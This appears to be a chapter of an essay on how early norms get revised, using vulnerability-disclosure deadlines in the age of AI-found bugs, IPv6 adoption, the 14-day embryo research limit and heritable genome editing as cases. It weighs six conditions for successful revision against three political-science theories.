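In its early years the CERT Coordination Center passed reports to vendors and usually published nothing until a fix was ready. A vendor could therefore keep a flaw secret by not fixing it. People who found flaws grew frustrated and posted full details on Bugtraq, a mailing list that began in 1993, often with code that exploited the flaw. Administrators could use the code to test their machines, but attackers could also use it to break in. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called publishing such details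 "information anarchy".

In 2000 a hacker who used the name Rain Forest Puppy published a compromise called RFPolicy, which gave a vendor five working days to answer a report. The finder could publish if the vendor didn't answer, but was otherwise expected to wait while the two worked together, with no deadline for a fix. That October, CERT adopted a policy of publishing vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for especially serious threats and for flaws that required a change to an established standard.

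In February 2002 Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal tried to turn such practices into an IETF document. They proposed that vendors acknowledge a report within seven days and try to fix the flaw within 30. They withdrew their draft a month later, after IETF participants objected that the organisation wrote technical protocols and should not tell people how to behave. Approval would have given the rules more authority, but there would still have been no penalty for breaking them.

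Project Zero started in 2014 with a 90-day deadline. That was twice as long as CERT's, but Project Zero had much more influence on vendors.

### Why one team could move an industry

Someone who finds a flaw can set a disclosure deadline without waiting for anyone else, just as a site owner can turn on HTTPS. Project Zero's researchers found the flaws themselves, so they alone decided when to publish. The IETF draft had needed agreement from people with opposing interests, any of whom could hold it up.

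Project Zero also applied one rule to every vendor, including Google, which left little to negotiate. It enforced the deadline even when a patch was nearly ready. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained publicly, and the next month Project Zero added a 14-day grace period for vendors about to release a patch.

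If rushing out a fix would cost a vendor 50 and having an unfixed flaw published would cost it 200, the vendor will rush when it thinks the chance of publication is above 25%. A finder who often grants extensions may leave the vendor's estimate below 25%, while one who always publishes on time raises it to 100%.

Not every finder could have done this. In 2005 Cisco went to court to stop a researcher, Michael Lynn, from discussing a flaw in its routers. Google could afford lawyers, and could pay skilled people to keep finding serious flaws in products almost everyone used. Its team became a control point because vendors knew they would hear from it again.

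### Do deadlines speed up patches?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) compared how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after public disclosure. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if an undisclosed flaw had a 2% chance of getting a patch on a given day, disclosure would raise that chance to almost 5%. The study measured the effect of publication itself, while a deadline works mostly through the threat of publication.

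Project Zero's own figures are encouraging. Of the first 154 flaws that it reported and vendors fixed, 85% were fixed within 90 days. The share was 95% for flaws both reported and fixed after October 2014. The average time to a fix fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. However, the deadline may not explain these results, because there was no comparison group and vendors were also investing more in security for other reasons.

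The Zero Day Initiative, a rival programme that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, offers a rough comparison. It allows vendors 120 days. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,417 of its reports and found that the median time to a released fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Vendors may be working to whichever deadline they face, but the two programmes report different flaws to different vendors, so the gap could have other causes.

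### The odds that someone else finds the flaw

Researchers at the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that outsiders found about 5.7% of secret software flaws each year, based on about 200 flaws for which a private group had working exploits. If the rate is constant, outsiders would find about 1.4% of such flaws within 90 days (1 − 0.943^(90/365)), so a vendor that took the full 90 days ran little risk of rediscovery.

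The premise was weaker than this figure suggests. In the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 reported flaws in browsers, Android and an encryption library. They found that 15–20% were discovered independently more than once within a year. For Android, the share was 20% within 90 days. RAND's collection consisted of flaws that experts had kept for attacks, and these flaws were probably harder to find than ordinary ones.

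If a share *q* of flaws is rediscovered within 90 days, the share rediscovered within *T* days is

1 − (1 − *q*)^(*T*/90).

The last column below assumes that *q* is 30%, which is an illustration and not a measurement.

| Length of window | Rediscovered at RAND's rate | Rediscovered if *q* is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.4% | 30% |
| 60 days | 1.0% | 21% |
| 45 days | 0.7% | 16% |
| 30 days | 0.5% | 11% |

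The formula assumes that an undiscovered flaw is as likely to be found on day 80 as on day 5. The Android figures fit this at first. A rate of 20% in 90 days implies 14% in 60, and the measured figure was 13.9%. But the formula implies 26% by day 120, and the measured figure was only a little over 21%. AI could make the rate much more uneven, because when a new model appears, many people may run it on the same code in the same week. If all the rediscoveries came in the first ten days, cutting the window from 90 days to 30 would prevent none of them.

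A shorter deadline also protects users only if it makes vendors fix flaws sooner. Suppose finders report 100 flaws and the vendor always fixes them just before a 90-day deadline. If *q* is 30%, other people find 30 of the flaws before they are fixed. With a 30-day deadline that the vendor always meets, they find about 11. But if the vendor still needs 90 days for half the flaws, finders publish those 50 after 30 days, before they are fixed, and other people find about 6 of the remaining 50 before their fixes. Other people then learn of 56 flaws before they are fixed, compared with 30 under the 90-day deadline.

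In this example, the shorter deadline is better only if the vendor meets it for at least 79% of flaws. At RAND's rediscovery rate, the vendor would have to meet it for about 99%. A high rediscovery rate is therefore a good reason to shorten deadlines, but vendors still have to fix flaws faster. The comparison overstates the short deadline's benefit by treating everyone who rediscovers a flaw as an attacker. It also understates that benefit by ignoring the steps users can take after publication, such as turning off the affected feature.

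### What people measured in 2026

The number of people looking for flaws has grown. Lbath and colleagues counted public records of flaws, known as CVEs, and found 89,749 from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The number of different finders credited rose from 3,987 to 10,326, and 70% of the 2026 credits went to people who had never received one before. RAND's rate dates from a time when far fewer people could do this work.

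Maintainers have noticed more duplicate reports. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who works on the Linux kernel's security list, as saying that the list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and now received between five and ten a day. He said that two people now reported the same flaw every day, which had never happened before. New kernel documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, says that several researchers using AI often find the same flaw on the same day.

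Experiments give mixed results:

- In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), researchers gave three models the files that contained six flaws linked to Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos. GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none.
- In *HoF-Bench* (2026), a smaller version of GPT-5.6 found 65 of 95 flaws that AI had previously discovered, after four attempts at each. Forty runs by ten models together found 84.
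- The security company Echo ran three models on the same three open source projects. According to Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, they found 121 distinct possible flaws after filtering. All three models found only one of these, two models found 20, and the other 100 came from a single model.
- Markovic (2026), in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*, reports a similar lack of overlap in another vendor's study.

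These findings conflict less than they seem to. The first two tests measured how often a model can find a chosen flaw, while Echo counted how often models happened to find the same ones. If code contains many undiscovered flaws, two finders may seldom find the same one, even though a large group has a good chance of finding any particular flaw. Suppose each finder has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw during the window. If their searches are independent, three finders have a 14% chance of finding it between them, and 20 have a 64% chance.

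Rediscovery has clearly risen, but this evidence doesn't establish how often flaws are rediscovered within 90 days, so any particular percentage is still a guess. Duplicate reports come disproportionately from popular software, and the experiments don't show how many people search a given program each week or how many of the finders are attackers. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers had used about one in a hundred of the flaws AI had found.

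The PHP case in October 2026 best illustrates what vendors fear. PHP runs a large share of the world's websites. Three parties reported the same flaw in it within six weeks, and Lbath and colleagues record that attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that the security firm Calif found a critical flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol and that another firm, Wiz, independently found both flaws in the case. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, compares the case to Kaminsky's 2008 flaw in the domain name system, which also required many companies to prepare in secret. She expects many more such cases as finders use AI to examine the same basic software.

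### The revisions of November 2026

Project Zero announced its new policy on 13 November, and Anthropic announced its own three days later. Both policies concern flaws in ordinary software, not in AI models.

| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Previous deadline | 90 days to fix, plus 30 for users to install the patch | 90 days |
| New deadline | 90 days from 13 November 2026, 60 from 2 February 2027, 30 from 3 January 2028 | 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws, 45 for the rest |
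| Which reports Anthropic's change covers | – | Those it sends from 1 January 2027 |
| Full details after a patch | On the deadline, whenever the patch came out | 30 days after the patch, previously 45 |
| Flaws under attack | Google's separate policy | Seven days, as before |

Project Zero now publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it to the vendor, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. Under the old policy, it published 30 days after the patch, so a flaw patched on day 10 was published on day 40, and one patched on day 89 was published on day 119. Both would now be published on day 90, which gives users 80 days to install the first patch but only one day to install the second.

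Project Zero's new policy drops the 30-day grace period and no longer depends on whether Project Zero and the vendor agree that a flaw is fixed. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) gives three reasons. First, several people, some of them malicious, are now more likely to find the same flaw. Second, attackers can use AI to work out a flaw from its patch so fast that the extra 30 days no longer protected anyone and gave a false sense of secrecy. Third, Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can't negotiate with vendors over each one.

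Project Zero consulted the vendors it reports to most often, and they persuaded it to shorten the deadline in steps. They mainly objected that an immediate cut would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. They also warned that companies might fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more serious ones reported by others, and that a vendor with no hope of meeting a deadline might stop trying. The schedule gives vendors almost 14 months to prepare for the 30-day deadline.

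Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says two earlier assumptions no longer hold: that fixes move at human speed and that independent rediscovery is unlikely. The company says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no figure. It will allow longer for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a new specification, an exception CERT also made in 2000. If a maintainer doesn't reply, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) points out that some of the company's serious reports have already passed the 90-day deadline without publication. Maintainers of the affected software get another 30 days.

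The two organisations disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its disclosure deadline. Anthropic sets shorter deadlines for serious flaws because they do more harm. Silvanovich argues that severity shouldn't affect the deadline because it doesn't change the chance that an attacker finds the flaw. Both claims can be true, since expected damage depends on both the harm a flaw can do and the chance that an attacker finds it. A single deadline for all flaws is easier to automate and avoids disputes over severity, which matters more as the number of reports grows.

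Evidence for the claim about patches is also mixed. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes how attackers probed Madhavapeddy's own server for a flaw in a web library minutes after he publicly proposed a fix. But Lbath and colleagues found no general speed-up in attacks. For flaws that the US government listed as exploited within 90 days, the median delay between the public record and the listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. These data may miss quiet attacks.

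The premise about faster fixes looks weakest. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models write patches for six complex flaws. The models seldom closed every route of attack without breaking something else, though the test used models from earlier in 2026 and deliberately hard cases. Chrome's developers, however, fixed flaws from reports that credited AI in a median of 16 to 26 days, compared with 36 to 45 days for outside reports in general. A well-staffed vendor may be able to meet a 30-day deadline that a small project can't.

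### The burden on maintainers

Volunteers maintain much of the open source software that companies depend on, and they can't hire more people when vulnerability reports arrive faster. Manufacturers build curl, a program for transferring data, into billions of devices. Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that its seven-person security team received three or four reports a week. By October 2026 about ten were arriving each day, according to his weekly note of 24 October.

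In response, curl has told finders since 26 October to post low- and medium-severity flaws in public, and it keeps only high and critical flaws private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg attributes the change entirely to the flood of reports and says more than 90% of past submissions could quickly be judged below high severity. Handling flaws in public also lets outsiders help assess and fix them. In *Dear Open Source Developers* (2026), Bressers urges other projects to do the same.

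The Linux kernel's maintainers went further for flaws found with AI. Their documentation tells finders to treat these flaws as already public, according to *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list* (Tom's Hardware). Torvalds argued that such flaws are practically never secret, and that a private list prevents finders from seeing what others have sent. Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the Go programming language, argues more generally in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that maintainers owed finders a quick answer because finders offered rare insight and kept it confidential, but that anyone can now get the insight from a model. Echo's results count against part of this reasoning, since an attacker who runs one model may miss what a finder discovered with another.

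Shorter deadlines would be hard on projects that already can't keep up with reports. Lbath and colleagues report that maintainers had fixed 25% (464 of 1,871) of the flaws that Anthropic sent after review by an outside firm, and 5% of another 3,216 that it sent directly. These shares will rise because some of the reports were recent, but they are far below the 79% in the example above. Where finders sent fewer, carefully chosen reports, maintainers fixed between 58% and 94%.

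Anthropic accepts that the new timelines add pressure. It promises to include a patch or workaround with each report where possible, and to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending a large batch. The deadlines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from its free scanning service, OSS Scanner. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that the service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email on 5 November, all but one of them rated low. Curl had asked for the scan, and he expected that others would otherwise have found and reported the same flaws one by one.

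### OpenAI and Red Hat

OpenAI puts more weight on the vendor's consent. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed timeline. OpenAI usually publishes only with permission, though it can go ahead without it if attackers are using the flaw or the vendor fails to act with enough care. This gives vendors more control, but it brings back some of the uncertainty that Project Zero's fixed rule removed, because they can't be sure when OpenAI will decide to publish without their permission.

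After the PHP case OpenAI proposed a process for critical flaws in widely used software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and test a fix.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare, such as hosting companies, get early notice.
3. The group brings in governments.
4. Maintainers widen the circle to more distributors and operators.
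5. After the patch comes out, the group helps people install it.

Maintainers decide who learns of a flaw and when. OpenAI did not set the length of the disclosure window and asked for advice on it. Every extra participant makes a leak more likely, and even a hint may be enough to find the flaw. Madhavapeddy found that his own AI agents could locate the flaw in his library when he told them roughly what it concerned.

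Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, emphasises trust between people. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that the speed of AI can't override a human process. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del "Vulnpocalypse"* (2026) explains that experts still have to confirm a flaw, judge its effects, write a reliable fix and advise the people who run the software. Companies like Red Hat have more to lose than most if details come out early, because they have to adapt fixes to many older versions. Even so, the work is necessary, and a deadline that leaves too little time for it may produce rushed patches.

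### Where the law enters

Finders' deadlines have no legal force, but vendors that sell in the European Union now have legal deadlines of their own. The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers most products that contain software or connect to a network. Since 11 September 2026 a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to:

- send an early warning within 24 hours;
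- send a fuller notification within 72 hours;
- send a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.

Manufacturers must send the reports to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency through a shared platform, and must also inform affected users. Severe security incidents that affect a product have similar deadlines, except that the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification. From December 2027 manufacturers must also handle flaws without delay and have a policy for coordinated disclosure. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

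The act doesn't set a deadline for finders to publish, and it doesn't require manufacturers to report flaws that nobody has exploited. Before an attack begins, most of the pressure to fix a flaw therefore still comes from Project Zero's deadlines. While the EU was negotiating the act, dozens of security experts warned that a 24-hour reporting rule would give governments a store of unfixed flaws that spies or thieves might exploit. The final text lets national teams delay sharing a report with one another for security reasons. The manufacturers' duties don't apply to volunteers who give their software away without doing business from it, and foundations that support open source projects have lighter duties.

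The 24-hour rule will be harder to revise than the norms set by vulnerability finders. Project Zero consulted vendors and then changed its deadline in a blog post, but the European Parliament and member governments would have to agree to amend the act.

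## Which conditions go with successful revision

Project Zero could change its disclosure deadline in a blog post, whereas OpenSSL took three years to replace a licence that almost none of its contributors defended. Six conditions might explain why some founding norms are easier to revise than others:

- few consents, so that a change takes effect once a small number of people agree to it;
- a control point;
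- an amendment procedure;
- evidence that tests the norm's premises;
- a gain to whoever moves first, even if nobody follows;
- a shock that draws attention to the norm.

### The cases side by side

In the table below, "text only" means a body such as the IETF can rewrite a specification but can't make anyone follow it. A dash means the condition doesn't apply. For example, nobody can move first when a project changes its licence as a whole.

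| Case | Few consents | Control point | Amendment procedure | Evidence | First mover gains | Shock | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web encryption | Yes | Used | Text only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly all traffic encrypted |
| Routing security | Partly | Used from 2019 | Text only | Yes | No | Yes | Over half of routes signed, after 13 years |
| DNSSEC in .com | No | Unused | Text only | Yes | No | Yes | About 5% of domains signed |
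| DNSSEC in .nl and .se | No | Used | Text only | Yes | Yes | Yes | About half or more signed |
| Bulk mail | No | Used from 2024 | Text only | Yes | No | No | Slow for over 15 years, then quick |
| OpenSSL licence | No | None | No | – | – | No | Replaced in three years |
| Wikipedia licence | Yes | Used | Yes | – | – | No | Replaced in seven months |
| Linux kernel licence | No | None | No | – | – | No | Kept, mostly by choice |
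| Recombinant DNA rules, 1976–78 | Yes | Unused | No | Yes | Yes | No | Frozen for 30 months |
| Recombinant DNA rules, 1979–82 | Yes | Used | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Relaxed in 13 sets of changes |
| Pathogen research | Yes | Used from 2012 | No | Partly | No | Yes | New policies layered on |
| Disclosure deadlines | Yes | Used | No | Mixed | Yes | In 2026 | 90 days spread, and the 2026 cuts are too new to judge |

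Ten of the twelve cases in the table have a control point, so having one does little to explain which revisions succeeded. The cases differed in whether the control point's owner used it. Gmail could have required authenticated mail long before 2024, but doing so would have blocked too many legitimate senders. NIH had full authority over its rules during the 30 months in which it left them unchanged.

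Shocks have not reliably led to revision. Kaminsky's attack on the domain name system alarmed the whole industry, yet most .com domains are still unsigned, while Wikipedia and OpenSSL changed their licences without a crisis. Shocks seem to matter most where the people under a norm don't want to change it, as in pathogen research. Evidence against a norm's premise is also common in the table, including in the rows where little changed.

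Amendment procedures and gains for first movers look more important than the other conditions, because some pairs of cases differ in little else. Wikipedia had an amendment procedure and OpenSSL didn't. Companies earned discounts for signing .nl and .se domain names with DNSSEC, but not for signing .com names.

### What three theories predict

The political scientist Paul Pierson applied Arthur's argument about increasing returns to politics in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). He expected political arrangements to be even harder to reverse than market ones. People can achieve little in politics unless others act with them, and laws bind even those who would rather leave. People in power can use it to entrench themselves, and it is hard to tell which policy caused which result. Competition rarely removes inefficient rules the way it removes inefficient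 firms, and politicians give little weight to benefits that arrive after the next election.

This fits .com, where nobody gains by acting alone, and the years when the recombinant DNA rules stayed frozen and opponents could contest every proposed change. It fits the next years of those rules badly, because a government agency then revised them repeatedly. Pierson's theory is also more useful for explaining why a norm lasts than for predicting when it will change. He could fairly reply that the sources of increasing returns have to weaken first, and that free certificates weakened one of them for the web.

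Mahoney and Thelen predict the form that change will take. They ask whether defenders of the old rule can block a change, and whether the people who apply the rule have room to interpret it:

| | Little room to interpret | Much room to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can block change | Layering | Drift |
| Defenders can't block change | Displacement | Conversion |

The theory's predictions fit the internet protocols well. Nobody could force other networks to give up the old versions, so engineers added signatures on top of them. The predictions also fit LLVM, where each contributor could withhold consent and the project ran its old and new licences side by side for years. But OpenSSL's contributors had the same veto, and the project still replaced its licence by deleting the code of those who refused. The theory also doesn't distinguish layers that succeeded, such as HTTPS, from those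 that failed, such as DNSSEC in .com.

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, 1998) describes how new norms spread among countries. Committed individuals, or "norm entrepreneurs", first persuade some governments. Once roughly a third of countries have adopted the norm, including those whose absence would defeat its purpose, the rest follow quickly to look legitimate. Eventually people take the norm for granted.

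Project Zero resembles the norm entrepreneurs in Finnemore and Sikkink's "International Norm Dynamics and Political Change", and routing security grew fastest after the most important carriers had joined, as the paper's model would predict. The paper's suggestion that adopters seek esteem during the rapid stage fits less well. Most small websites adopted encryption because a hosting company did it for them or because browser warnings would have scared off visitors, and few of their owners were seeking anyone's esteem. With DNSSEC, large operators such as Google began checking signatures, but most domain owners still didn't sign their domains.

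Each of the three theories explains only part of the table. Pierson explains why early norms persist by default, Mahoney and Thelen explain what form change takes, and Finnemore and Sikkink explain how a norm spreads once it has powerful supporters. Three more cases test the six conditions, starting with one in which revision should have been slow.

### IPv6

Every packet on the internet carries a numeric address. IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol in general use since 1983, has 32-bit addresses, which allows about 4.3 billion of them. By the early 1990s engineers could see that this would not be enough. *The Recommendation for the IP Next Generation Protocol* (Bradner and Mankin, 1995) reported a forecast that addresses would run out between 2005 and 2011. The IETF published the replacement, IPv6, with 128-bit addresses, in December 1995. The central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out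 in February 2011.

The community had an official successor to IPv4, a correct prediction and 15 years' notice, but in mid-2012 fewer than 1% of Google's users connected to it over IPv6. By 2025 close to half did.

IPv4 and IPv6 can't communicate directly, so a company that gives its computers only IPv6 addresses cuts them off from every site that has only IPv4. Most adopters therefore run both. This layering is harder than the earlier calculation suggested. There, a member would add the new norm once a quarter of the others had it, but the calculation assumed that those others had dropped the old norm. If they keep it, a member who does nothing can still reach everybody and get 1 from each. Adding the new norm, at the same cost of 0.5, then gains her only 2 − 1 = 1 from each adopter, so she waits until half have adopted it. A web page looks the same over either version, and if the new norm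 also gives only 1, she gains nothing by adding it and never does.

Layering makes a new norm easier to adopt but also removes the penalty for ignoring it. The lack of a penalty may be the main reason IPv6 was adopted so slowly.

People found ways to live with the shortage, which weakened the penalty it should have imposed. *The IP Network Address Translator (NAT)* (Egevang and Francis, 1994) proposed letting many machines share public addresses as a short-term solution. Home routers still do this. Organisations also began to trade spare addresses. In 2011, Microsoft bought 666,624 from the bankrupt company Nortel for $7.5 million, or $11.25 each. A shortage is a weak shock when people can foresee it and it reaches them as a gradually rising price.

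Mobile carriers adopted IPv6 earlier than most because they had the most to gain. At the price Microsoft paid, IPv4 addresses for 100 million phones would have cost more than $1.1 billion. A carrier can instead give phones only IPv6 addresses and translate their traffic to sites that still use only IPv4. It needs less translation equipment as more sites adopt IPv6. Apple used its control over iPhone apps in June 2016, when it began requiring new apps to work on IPv6-only networks. In February 2024, Amazon's cloud service began charging half a cent an hour, or about $44 a year, for each public IPv4 address.

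The move to IPv6 fits the pattern because evidence and an official replacement achieved little until some large organisations gained by switching to IPv6 or made others pay for staying on IPv4.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The 14-day limit should have been easier to change. In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that nobody grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament made this law in 1990 and required researchers to stop earlier if the primitive streak appears, which is the first visible sign of the body's axis. An embryo can rarely split into twins after the streak forms. Warnock also wanted a limit that was simple to enforce. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her remark that "everyone can count up to 14".

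Most countries that permit embryo research adopted the 14-day limit. For the norm's first quarter-century, no one could keep an embryo alive in a dish for that long, so scientists could comply without giving up any experiments. Their compliance in that period is therefore not evidence that the norm had locked in, or even that they were holding back.

In 2016 two teams kept human embryos alive for 12 to 13 days and then stopped. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, says that scientists now destroy embryos at 14 days because of the law, not technical limits. Researchers want to study the following two weeks, when many miscarriages and birth defects begin. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit, according to Bristows' *Human embryo research*. Britain's regulator, the HFEA, recommended in 2024 that Parliament extend the limit to 28 days (BioNews,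 *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*).

The British rule is still the law ten years after it began to constrain anyone, although revision looks feasible by the six conditions. One parliament can change the rule, one regulator licenses all the research, and scientists in the first country to change its rule would have a head start. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics planned to publish a final report on the subject in autumn 2026. On its web page *Public dialogue*, updated on 3 December, the council still asks whether it is time to revisit the rule.

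Part of the explanation may be that the process is slow, since Parliament took six years to act on Warnock's report. But the limit also rests on different premises from the recombinant DNA rules. Biologists could show that a laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless, but no experiment can show how much moral weight an embryo has on day 15. The HFEA acknowledged that some people oppose all embryo research and that others want scientists to learn more from the first 14 days before asking for a longer limit. New culture methods removed a practical reason for not arguing about the limit, but they did not resolve the moral disagreement.

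So the limit may not be locked in. Many of the scientists bound by it want it changed, but a community's moral rules also belong to people who aren't scientists.

Meanwhile, the rule's scope has drifted because researchers can now build structures from stem cells that imitate early embryos, and the British rules do not cover them. In 2024 two organisations published a voluntary code for this work. The Nuffield Council favours separate legal provisions, partly because Australia's decision to treat the models as embryos effectively stopped research on them there. If Parliament takes that advice, it will layer a new rule alongside the old one.

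### Heritable genome editing

The norm against making genetically modified babies shows what happens when someone breaks a norm openly. In January 2015, 18 people, mostly biologists, met in Napa, California, to discuss CRISPR, a tool that had made editing DNA cheap and easy. Some of them then called on scientists to avoid any clinical use that would pass changes to future generations. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, describes this as a partial and temporary ban modelled on Asilomar. Laboratory research could continue, and its results might justify lifting the ban.

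In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A court later revealed that there was a third child. He spent three years in prison and paid a fine of three million yuan, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*. Foong (2025) records in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* that China changed its law and that He Jiankui has since returned to gene-editing research without government support.

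People tightened the norm after the violation, because almost everyone with authority thought the rule was right and its enforcement too weak. A shock draws attention to a norm but doesn't determine which way people will change it. In 2020, an international commission tried to provide something like an amendment procedure by setting out conditions under which editing might become acceptable.

One condition is very hard to meet because editing often changes only some of an embryo's cells, and a clinic can remove only a few for testing. If a tenth of the cells carry a wrong edit and the clinic tests five at random, all five will look correct about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The commission found it difficult to imagine a test that could check every cell, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026).

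Guttinger sees a deeper problem, which is that nobody can learn how an edited person fares over a lifetime without first creating one. A precautionary ban can end safely if people can study the danger without running the risk. Airlines once banned electronic devices during take-off and landing, and regulators relaxed the rule after manufacturers tested the devices on aircraft without passengers. Biologists could likewise study recombinant bacteria inside a sealed laboratory. It therefore matters to the condition about evidence whether people can obtain that evidence while still obeying the norm.

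Several control points support the ban. Since 2016 Congress has attached a clause to the annual budget that stops the FDA from acknowledging an application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Walters and colleagues point out that the clause also blocked mitochondrial replacement, a treatment that uses a donor's egg to avoid passing on certain diseases, though Congress had not intended this. Undark reports that the Broad Institute, which licenses some of the most precise editing tools, forbids licensees to use them for heritable changes.

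These barriers are national or contractual, so companies can look for ways around them. In 2025, three American startups were reported to be considering heritable editing. One, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and a co-founder started a new company. A journalist told KQED that another of the three, Preventive, was exploring other jurisdictions, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal.

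Three professional societies responded in May 2025 by calling for a ten-year moratorium, and ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeated the call that November. In August 2026, Smith and Hunt's *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026) asked for a moratorium for "at least the next 10 years", which would end more than a year later. Smith and Hunt cite unproven safety, unresolved ethical questions and a lack of medical need. The last point is strong because most couples at risk can already have embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Undark cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen births a year in the US involve couples who would be almost certain to pass on one of 19 inherited disorders.

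The safety premise is changing faster. In 2026 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University reported editing human embryos with a method that changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (Knoepfler, 2026) called the work exciting and argued for a temporary moratorium because of it. If the technical objections weaken, the norm will depend more on the ethical ones, as the 14-day limit already does.

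### How far to trust the pattern

The table has twelve rows, several from the same community, and six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, so no statistical method could separate the conditions' effects. The ratings also depend on the judgement of someone who knows how each case ended. For example, calling a control point "unused" comes close to saying that the revision had stalled.

Because the cases are famous, they can show a pattern that doesn't exist among norms in general. Suppose that 100 norms have a control point and 100 don't, and that people revise exactly half of each group, so control points make no difference. Historians record 40 of the 50 revisions to norms with a control point, because the large organisations that make them announce them, but only 10 of the 50 revisions to norms without one. They record 20 of the 50 failures in each group. Among the recorded norms,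 people revised 40 of the 60 with a control point (67%) and 10 of the 30 without one (33%).

Choosing cases by their outcome creates a similar problem. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The researchers looked for technologies that people had strong reasons to pursue but had held back from. Such cases prove that restraint is possible and can suggest how it works, but they can't show how often it fails.

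Early norms that vanished leave even less trace. *Netiquette Guidelines*, which the IETF published in 1995, advised people to keep their email signatures to about four lines. Nobody campaigned against this advice or voted to repeal it, but people joined the internet without hearing of it. If most founding norms end this way, a collection of only locked-in and formally revised norms makes early choices look much more important than they were. Wikipedia's archive avoids this bias because it is complete, and most of the early rule pages in it never became central.

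Judging success in hindsight adds another distortion. Relaxing the recombinant DNA rules looks wise because the bacteria turned out to be harmless. If one had caused an epidemic in 1983, people would now cite the same meetings and votes as a standard example of scientists weakening a rule for their own convenience.

The conditions also tend to occur together. Web encryption had nearly all of them, so we can't tell from its success which ones it needed. Comparisons between similar cases are more informative than the table as a whole, and they provide the strongest support for amendment procedures and first-mover gains. Even for these two conditions, other explanations are possible. For example, the threat of legislation had also faded by 1979, when NIH's new procedure began to work, which could also explain the successful revision.

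### Ease of revision and its direction

If people can easily correct a norm, they can also easily weaken it. AI Impacts describes a taboo among climate scientists on research into geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. The editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on geoengineering had risen more than twentyfold. Whether that was a correction or a loss depends on whether the taboo was right, and we can't tell that from the speed of the change.

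Suppose that an easy procedure for revising norms would fix 80% of bad norms over ten years but also weaken 30% of good ones, while a hard procedure would fix 20% and weaken 5%. If weakening a good norm does as much harm as keeping a bad one, the easy procedure is better when more than 29% of norms are bad. If it does four times as much harm, the threshold rises to 63%. Flexibility is therefore most valuable when the founders knew little and mistakes are easy to reverse.

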